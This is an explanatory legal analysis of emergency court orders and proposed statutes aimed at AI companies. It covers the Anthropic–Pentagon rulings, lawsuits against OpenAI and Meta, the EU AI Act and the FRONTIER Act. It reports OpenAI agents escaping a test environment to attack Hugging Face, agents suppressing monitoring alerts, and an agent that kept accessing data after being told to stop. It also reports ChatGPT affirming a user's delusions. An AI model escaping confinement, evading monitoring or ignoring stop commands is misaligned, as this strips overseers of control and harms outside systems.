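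Once a model is running on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. The memo's main warning, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, was therefore wrong, and the government stopped defending it in court. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had raised the concern in advance. Microsoft's assurance to the judge in the No-IP case had gone unchallenged for a similar reason, since No-IP was not told of the case beforehand.

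Judge Lin accepted that a hearing can wait in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the government freezes it. But the government has to show a particular need for haste. Otherwise, it must disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond, at least in writing, before acting. The judge relied on D.C. Circuit decisions, including one from nine days earlier about the Chinese company Hesai.

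### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was much more cautious about interfering. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it sped up the case and heard argument on 19 May.

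A D.C. Circuit majority upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

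The judges disagreed most sharply about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The statute covers anyone who may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. CCIA, a technology industry group, supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson made much the same objection.

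The two statutes are worded differently, which explains part of the split between the courts, but not why one court found illegal retaliation and a denied hearing while the other found neither.

Part of that disagreement comes from how the judges thought about future models. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas said at the May argument that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". That is a fair reason to ask whether the department can trust its supplier over the long term, but a weak one for skipping a hearing because, as Judge Lin pointed out, the department decides when to install each new version and can ask its questions before then.

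Both rulings are in force. The department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under section 4713, but it can't enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's appeal against the March injunction was still on hold in October.

### The request for a rehearing

Even the quicker of the two courts would probably have been too slow to help Anthropic in June. With the stay, Judge Lin's injunction could take effect no sooner than 24 days after the complaint, and the export controls lasted 18 days. A judge could have granted a TRO sooner, but HSF Kramer concludes that companies in this position may do better to negotiate. Anthropic could negotiate because the government wanted its cooperation, but Legion had no such bargaining power. When a company negotiates instead of suing, courts also don't get to rule on the limits of the department's authority.

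On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Pentagon case. The company argues in its petition that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

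If the full court rehears the case, it could rule for Anthropic just by adopting Henderson's reading of "manipulate". It would then not need to decide whether the department should have heard the company first, which matters far more for the next emergency order against an AI developer.

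## Asking courts to restrain AI companies and users

Judges have been much more willing to block one person from using ChatGPT than to stop a company from building AI models. Between May 2025 and November 2026, plaintiffs' requests ranged from a stalking victim's request to keep one man off a chatbot to a request to stop five developers from making any new models.

### One user's account

In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. Her lawyers say in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that ChatGPT affirmed the man's delusions, including that he had cured sleep apnea, and generated dozens of fake psychological reports about Doe. They say he sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues, left her threatening voicemails, and used ChatGPT to encode a death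 threat that he sent to her and her family.

In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal, but the next day it restored the account and apologised to him. Doe reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January on charges that included making bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and on 8 April he left custody because the state had taken too long to move him to a treatment facility.

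Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day and sued on 9 April. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn granted a TRO that kept the account locked until 6 May, when the court was to consider a longer injunction. The judge also gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

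The order came four days after the complaint but 151 days after Doe's report to OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had suspended the account. OpenAI says it did so on 8 April, while Doe's lawyers say it agreed to on 9 April, after learning of their motion. The TRO made the suspension a duty enforceable by contempt, which mattered because OpenAI had reversed itself once before. The man could still have tried another company's chatbot. The logs may have been the more useful part of the order, since they could show whether he was planning to hurt Doe, and she could take them to the police.

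California calls such a request "ex parte" even when the other side has notice. OpenAI's lawyers knew about this one four days before the hearing and had said they would appear. But the man was not a defendant, and the application records notice only to OpenAI. He could fairly object that a judge cut off his account and disclosed his private conversations without hearing from him.

The objection to the lock is weak, because the judge could restore the account later. The disclosure is harder to undo, because Doe's lawyers will remember what they read. Judge Kahn could have examined the logs privately first and released only the parts about Doe and other possible targets, but that might have taken several days, and the man was already free. Given the threats, handing over at least the relevant parts at once seems justified.

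The legal test also favoured Doe. Instead of applying *Winter*'s four separate requirements, California judges weigh both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm to each side, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. Losing one user cost OpenAI almost nothing, so Doe did not need an especially strong claim. Four nonprofits later asked the same San Francisco court to halt AI development at five companies, but such an order could cost the companies billions.

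### When AI agents keep working after an order

OpenAI can obey an order to lock an account on its own servers, but someone who runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, may find it harder to comply with an order. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl, in federal court in California. It alleged that Brown had used its confidential information to build Signyl's machine-learning models. Soon after suing, Capconvert obtained a TRO that barred the defendants from using its information and from using any bots or agents they had developed, trained or prompted with it.

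Brown told his AI agent to "Stop working" and to disable all its scheduled jobs, but it kept accessing and using Capconvert's data. He blamed a background process that was still running. On 28 July 2026, a magistrate judge found that the defendants had violated the temporary restraining order, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The judge held that Brown had to refrain from using the agents at all, so his distinction between their actions and his own "rings hollow". Brown also argued that he was a layman, but there was no evidence that he had asked an expert whether his commands would work.

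Telling an agent to stop works only if the agent acts on the message. It is safer to end the agent's processes, remove its jobs from the scheduler, and revoke the passwords and keys it uses to reach the data. The person should then check the access records for anything still reading the data. They also have to preserve those records, since wiping the whole system could destroy evidence. Brown faced a separate contempt claim for resisting an expert's examination of one of his devices.

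A US court can find someone in civil contempt even if they did not mean to disobey, but a party that took every reasonable step usually has a defence. A company that revoked its agents' access but missed one obscure copy would therefore be in a much better position than Brown.

This could get difficult for a company with thousands of agents. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If agents did this while a court order was in force, the company's own monitoring would be poor evidence of compliance. A judge could require access records that the agents cannot alter and have an outside expert inspect those records. The order could also list the access that the company must revoke and set a deadline.

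One magistrate judge's finding does not bind other courts, and this TRO was unusually explicit about bots. A vaguer order to "stop using" some data would make Brown's argument more plausible.

### Two refusals against Meta

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU. Meta had paused the plan in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request and was due to start training on 27 May. A consumer organisation from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had requested an injunction in summary proceedings, arguing that the training breached EU data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine people's data.

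The court found no breach in the quick review such proceedings allow. It thought Meta had a legitimate interest in training on the posts and no milder method that would work as well. People could also keep their posts out of the training data by objecting or making them private. The judges noted that the Irish regulator, which leads oversight of Meta's compliance in the EU, had reached a similar view. The ruling could not be appealed, though a full case was still possible.

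The timing suited an emergency order because Meta had announced when training would start, and it is hard to remove the influence of particular posts from a trained model. The organisation lost because the court thought Meta was probably acting lawfully. A judge with a few days to assess AI training is likely to give a regulator's opinion a lot of weight, which helps plaintiffs only when the regulator agrees with them.

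In April 2026, Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May. Twenty-six current and former employees sued, alleging that Meta had used several AI-assisted systems to score and rank people for dismissal. They said the systems relied on measures of output, which put anyone who had taken leave at a disadvantage.

Employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used AI to choose whom to lay off. Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco agreed that they had raised "serious questions" about whether the layoffs were lawful but denied a temporary restraining order. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that the employees listed five irreparable harms. The judge thought money or similar relief in arbitration could remedy four of them, including the loss of health insurance and unvested shares.

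The fifth concerned four plaintiffs with work visas that Meta sponsored. After the layoff, they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. The judge said this harm was probably irreparable and left open a preliminary injunction for those four. Meta also had to submit a sworn explanation of how and why it had selected them for the layoff.

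That last order is a sensible way to handle a dispute about AI. The employees could not see the systems that had allegedly ranked them, and an explanation would cost Meta far less than keeping 8,000 people on the payroll. It would also show whether AI had selected the four. As with the chat logs in Doe's case, a quick disclosure order can be useful even when the judge does not yet know enough to restrain anyone further.

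### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleged that ChatGPT was unsafe, especially for children, and that OpenAI had misled people about this. It asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

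The two sides then spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, which a US defendant can do without asking a judge. The company argued that the complaint raised a federal question because it cited the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law, and on 10 July it asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back to state court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

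The federal court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Florida's suit against OpenAI and returned the case to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (10 September 2026). Florida could have asked Judge Cannon for an emergency order before that ruling, but it would have been asking a court that Florida itself said had no power over the case.

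On 28 September, 119 days after suing, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, the state's version of a preliminary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, lists what the state wants. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
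- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and other human-like features, and from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

OpenAI could cite the 119 days as evidence that the matter was not urgent. Florida has a decent answer, because OpenAI's transfer of the case to federal court took up much of that time and many of the incidents in the motion came to light after June. The delay is a better argument against the demands about children, since the June complaint already described the dangers to them. The court seems not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

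### The two California suits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Florida cited the attack in its motion, and California made it the centre of its own lawsuit.

The nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued first, on 12 November. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) links the companies' systems to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

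California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, about seven weeks after sending it an investigative subpoena. The state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports that the state seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation.

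If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, those penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court instead counted every Californian misled by a false safety claim. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

| | Florida | Four nonprofits | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Five AI developers | The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC |
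| Legal grounds | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | Unfair competition | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Main order sought | No new models without independent guardrails, and no minors in Florida on ChatGPT | No new models developed or deployed | An end to the alleged unlawful practices and the nuisance |
| Emergency relief | Temporary injunction, requested 28 September | None mentioned in news reports of the filing | None mentioned in news reports of the filing |

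An injunction granted at the end of a lawsuit is not an emergency order, even if the complaint describes urgent harm. Unless the nonprofits or California also ask for a TRO or a preliminary injunction, the companies can carry on as before until the court decides the full case, which could take years.

The nonprofits have a practical reason to hesitate before seeking a preliminary injunction, because California courts normally require a private plaintiff who gets one to post security. If a halt cost the five companies a total of $1 billion a month, a bond covering a year would be $12 billion. The state of California is exempt from this requirement, and a Florida judge may excuse the state of Florida too.

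To sue under California's unfair-competition law, the nonprofits must also show that they themselves lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs may well succeed. The attorney general does not have to show a loss.

### How soon the harm would come

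Nobody can give a date for a catastrophe caused by a future AI model, whereas Doe could point to the day her stalker was released and Meta's employees to the day they would lose their jobs. The plaintiffs' evidence of likely harm mostly concerns smaller incidents. If OpenAI's agents broke into an outside system twice a year on average, there would be a 63% chance of at least one more break-in over the next six months, but that would not make a disaster likely. Florida cites reports of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

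Florida relies heavily on the industry's own warnings about the larger danger. It quotes Paul Christiano, who said there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" when he joined OpenAI's board in September. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report, says the motion also cites an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees that calls for enforced slowdowns if necessary.

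OpenAI can't easily call a danger fanciful when one of its directors has described it. But a harm with a 5% probability is not likely, even though any sensible person would call the risk "meaningful". Posner's formula would favour an order at that probability if the harm were large enough, whereas *Winter* would not. California's sliding scale lets a plaintiff make up for a weaker legal claim, but courts must still consider what harm the plaintiff is likely to suffer before trial.

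The plaintiffs' best answer comes from nuisance law. Courts have long been willing to treat explosives stored near houses as a nuisance before any explosion, because living with the danger is a harm. By analogy, the state would have to prove only that OpenAI's testing exposes people to an unreasonable risk now. The analogy is reasonable, but judges understand how explosives cause harm much better than how a future model might escape control.

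State governments can also use legal presumptions that the nonprofits can't. California can rely on the *IT Corp.* presumption about public harm if it is likely to win. Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government body sues to protect public safety. OpenAI could counter California's presumption by showing that the order would do it grave harm, but this would be harder to show if the order imposed new testing rules than if it halted development.

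### Whether an order would prevent it

The plaintiffs have to show that the defendants' wrongdoing causes the harm, and an order has to address that cause. Florida's demands fit some of the harms it describes better than others. Stopping new models would not help a child who is talking to the current ChatGPT. Keeping minors off the service would help that child if OpenAI could verify ages reliably, but it would not prevent a cyberattack by agents inside the company.

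California's theory is the most direct. The California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An order requiring OpenAI to isolate and supervise its test systems would address that failure without stopping development. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its isolation and monitoring, so it would argue that the order is unnecessary. California would answer that the company could relax these measures later.

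OpenAI might also argue that its agents acted on their own. That looks like a poor defence after the Capconvert ruling, even though Brown's case involved an existing court order. The Dutch judge in the Grok case similarly reasoned that the right company to restrain was the one that controlled the software.

A halt at one company might leave much of the danger in place, because its rivals would keep building similar models. OpenAI has complained that California singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Courts don't usually accept this defence from a polluter whose neighbours also pollute, since stopping one source still reduces the total. The defence is stronger if people switch to a less careful developer. The nonprofits partly address the problem by suing five companies, but they left out many others, including every Chinese one.

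Plaintiffs can also cite a lead-paint case in which California courts held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted their product for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay to clean up houses that other people had painted. That precedent helps with causation, but it does not suggest that such a suit would be fast, since local governments began the case in 2000 and settled it in 2019.

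### What a judge would have to supervise

An order to "stop developing new models" would be hard to apply because developers constantly adjust existing models, and a judge would have to decide when an adjusted model counts as new. A careless definition could stop OpenAI from fixing the faults that Florida complains about. Florida also demands independent guardrails, which raises the questions of who would approve them and by what standard.

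Florida can answer that the judge wouldn't have to assess safety personally. An outside expert would approve the guardrails, and the judge would only check that OpenAI had obtained the approval. There are precedents. A committee of three technical experts helped enforce the 2002 settlement of the US government's competition case against Microsoft, and judges appoint monitors to supervise long-running orders against botnets. But those experts had a settled order to enforce, while Florida's would also have to develop a safety standard, probably within weeks.

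The judge could start with a much narrower order. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The order could require OpenAI to give the court and the state two weeks' notice before resuming, and to explain what had changed. Judge Kahn did something similar in Doe's case, where the order made a voluntary suspension binding and produced information for the next hearing. A notice order would also test Florida's claim that OpenAI wants the government to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI has said it favours rules for the whole industry, which is different from consenting to an order that binds only itself.

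### Speech

OpenAI would probably challenge Florida's demands about what ChatGPT can say as prior restraints. The ban on first-person language looks weakest, because it dictates how every answer is worded. A notice that the user is talking to a machine would address most of the deception and restrict much less speech. The state has a stronger case when it asks OpenAI to stop making false safety claims, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The court would first have to decide which claims are false.

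Keeping all minors off ChatGPT would also be hard to defend. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011. In 2025, it let Texas require pornography sites to check users' ages, but general chatbots have legitimate uses for children, such as help with algebra.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to say in May 2025 that they were. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her lawsuit differs from Florida's motion because damages awarded afterward don't prevent anyone from speaking.

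An order about how OpenAI tests its agents raises the fewest problems, because breaking into another company's computers is conduct rather than speech. A ban on developing any new model is harder to justify, because it would block many lawful answers to prevent a few dangerous actions.

### A state order with effects everywhere

OpenAI develops its models mainly in California. If a county court in Florida stopped this work, its order would affect researchers in San Francisco and ChatGPT users worldwide. The Australian regulator faced a similar problem with X, though US states share a constitution and generally have to respect each other's final judgments.

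The September motion went further than Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which asked the court to stop the challenged practices in Florida. Florida's best argument is that a model developed elsewhere can still hurt Floridians. In the motion, Florida says that only luck has kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid, and such an agent could be running anywhere. States can also set conditions on what people sell inside their borders. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold there, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

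That precedent would support an order against offering new models in Florida before an independent review. It gives less support for stopping the research. But an order limited to offering models in Florida would not cover an agent that attacks a Florida utility while OpenAI is testing it in California.

California faces less of this difficulty because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state has an obvious interest in how companies run dangerous tests on its territory. Even if OpenAI moved the work, a judge could still reach its employees and assets in California. The nonprofits also chose a California court, but their request would decide for the rest of the world whether five companies may release anything new. A judge worried about that could limit the first order to the most dangerous tests, which California's complaint describes in much more detail.

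## Emergency powers written for AI

A legislature can settle in advance some of the questions that Florida and California are now asking judges to decide, such as how dangerous a model must be before anyone may stop it. The European Union has done this in its AI Act. The US Congress has only competing drafts. California and New York require companies to report serious incidents but give no official the power to stop a model.

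The table compares two EU powers with two American proposals from 2026: the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July, and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

| | AI Act, Article 79 | AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A system presents a risk and breaches the Act | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
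| Who decides | A national regulator | The European Commission | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| How soon | After an evaluation and a deadline for fixing the problem | No set time | At once, if there is no time for notice | When the judge rules |
| Evidence | The regulator's evaluation | Company documents and the Commission's own tests | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | The department's own case |
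| How long | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit mentioned in news reports |
| Review | National courts, and objections from other EU countries | EU courts | A hearing in the department, then a court | The judge rules beforehand |

### The two EU powers

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. A national regulator that has good reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall the product within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the regulator can ban or restrict the product in its own country.

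The Commission and the other EU countries then have three months to object, or 30 days if the company broke one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. If somebody objects, the Commission must decide whether the measure is justified, normally within six months.

The company usually gets at least ten working days to comment before a regulator acts against it. In an urgent case, the regulator can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, which could easily take longer than all the other steps before the ban.

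Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the underlying software on which companies build many different products. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to a danger. Before making a request, the Commission can also discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

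The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a large-scale risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text does not apply that condition to a withdrawal or recall, although EU courts would still expect either measure to be proportionate.

Both powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May postpone most duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Regulators can't use Article 79 to enforce those duties until they start. The same amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. From then, a national regulator could use Article 79 against a feature like Grok's, which it could not have done in January.

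There seems to be no public record of anyone using either power to take a product or model off the market. Both look better suited to a harm that continues for months than to one that peaks within days.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

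The definition is fairly narrow, since losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report that attack only if it fitted another category. One such category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version that legislators first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

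Neither law lets an official suspend a model. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties for a missed report, but would need another law, such as the unfair-competition law California used against OpenAI, to ask a judge to order a company to stop. The reports could still save time in cases like Cruise's, where the regulator was slow to learn what happened.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it, so the details here are from the July version.

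Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

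- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, the definition can cover a present risk of a disaster that is not itself imminent. A 1% chance of a disaster next year might qualify if the Secretary considers 1% material. The bill would therefore cover improbable but enormous dangers that fail the *Winter* test, but it would leave a great deal to the Secretary's judgment.

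The definition would not clearly have settled the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic said that rival models could do everything in Amazon's report. The bill excludes already available information only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of this kind, which would count against Anthropic. But Anthropic could argue that help anyone can get from Kimi is "publicly available", so the first item on the list would not apply.

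The Secretary can issue a provisional order before preparing a technical assessment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger leaves no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing, and the order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The department must hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the hearing is within the department, before an officer whom the Secretary may choose. If the company asks on the first day and the Secretary rules 30 days later, the order lapses a week later, on day 38, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. In any case, it lapses after 45 days.

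A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

No court can review a provisional order before then, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. This is the bill's weakest point. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before a judge was allowed to look at the evidence.

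In other respects, the bill would have improved on the June letter. The Secretary could restrict one use of a model or one group of users and leave the rest running. The order would have to explain the danger and state what would end it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift the order. The order would also cover altered versions of the model and new ones trained on its outputs. However, the July text binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, much as Rule 65 does.

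The bill would make this the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have prevented the June letter, which the department could defend as a measure against foreign military intelligence. Under the bill, a company could sue on the grounds that the real reason for the letter was the danger of cyberattacks.

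### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October. The company had argued for a blocking power since before the June order. As Rozenshtein recounts, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

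The draft contains much of that protection. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but limits the causes to a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An independent evaluator who finds such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

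Safety advocates objected most strongly to the court's role. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). A sensible judge would do so anyway, since the department's whole case would be about that harm, but the developer's lawyers could still quote a list that names only the harms from the order.

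Another objection is that developers would choose and pay the evaluators, and the draft sets no licensing standard for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This also matters in emergencies, because the department might depend on an evaluator to tell it that something was wrong. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license evaluators and, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, give them the same 72 hours to refer an imminent risk.

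The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on the grounds of catastrophic risk. That wording could block much of what Florida and the four nonprofits are asking for.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse, and agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws, partly to make clearer that states can regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

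Cimino defended the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds as language taken from California law, though he said it was probably time to reconsider them. The comparison is a little misleading, because in SB 53 those figures help determine which dangers a company must plan for and report, while in Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may stop a model. Setting the threshold too high therefore does more damage in Anthropic's draft, and the FRONTIER Act has the same problem.

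Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on any other agency suspending a model, since the June letter in effect suspended one. Congress would need to specify which rule takes precedence.

### The Senate talks and the December bills

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill in September. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's draft, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

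The senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had published a text by mid-September. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), so the questions about evidence, duration and review are still unanswered for the Senate plan.

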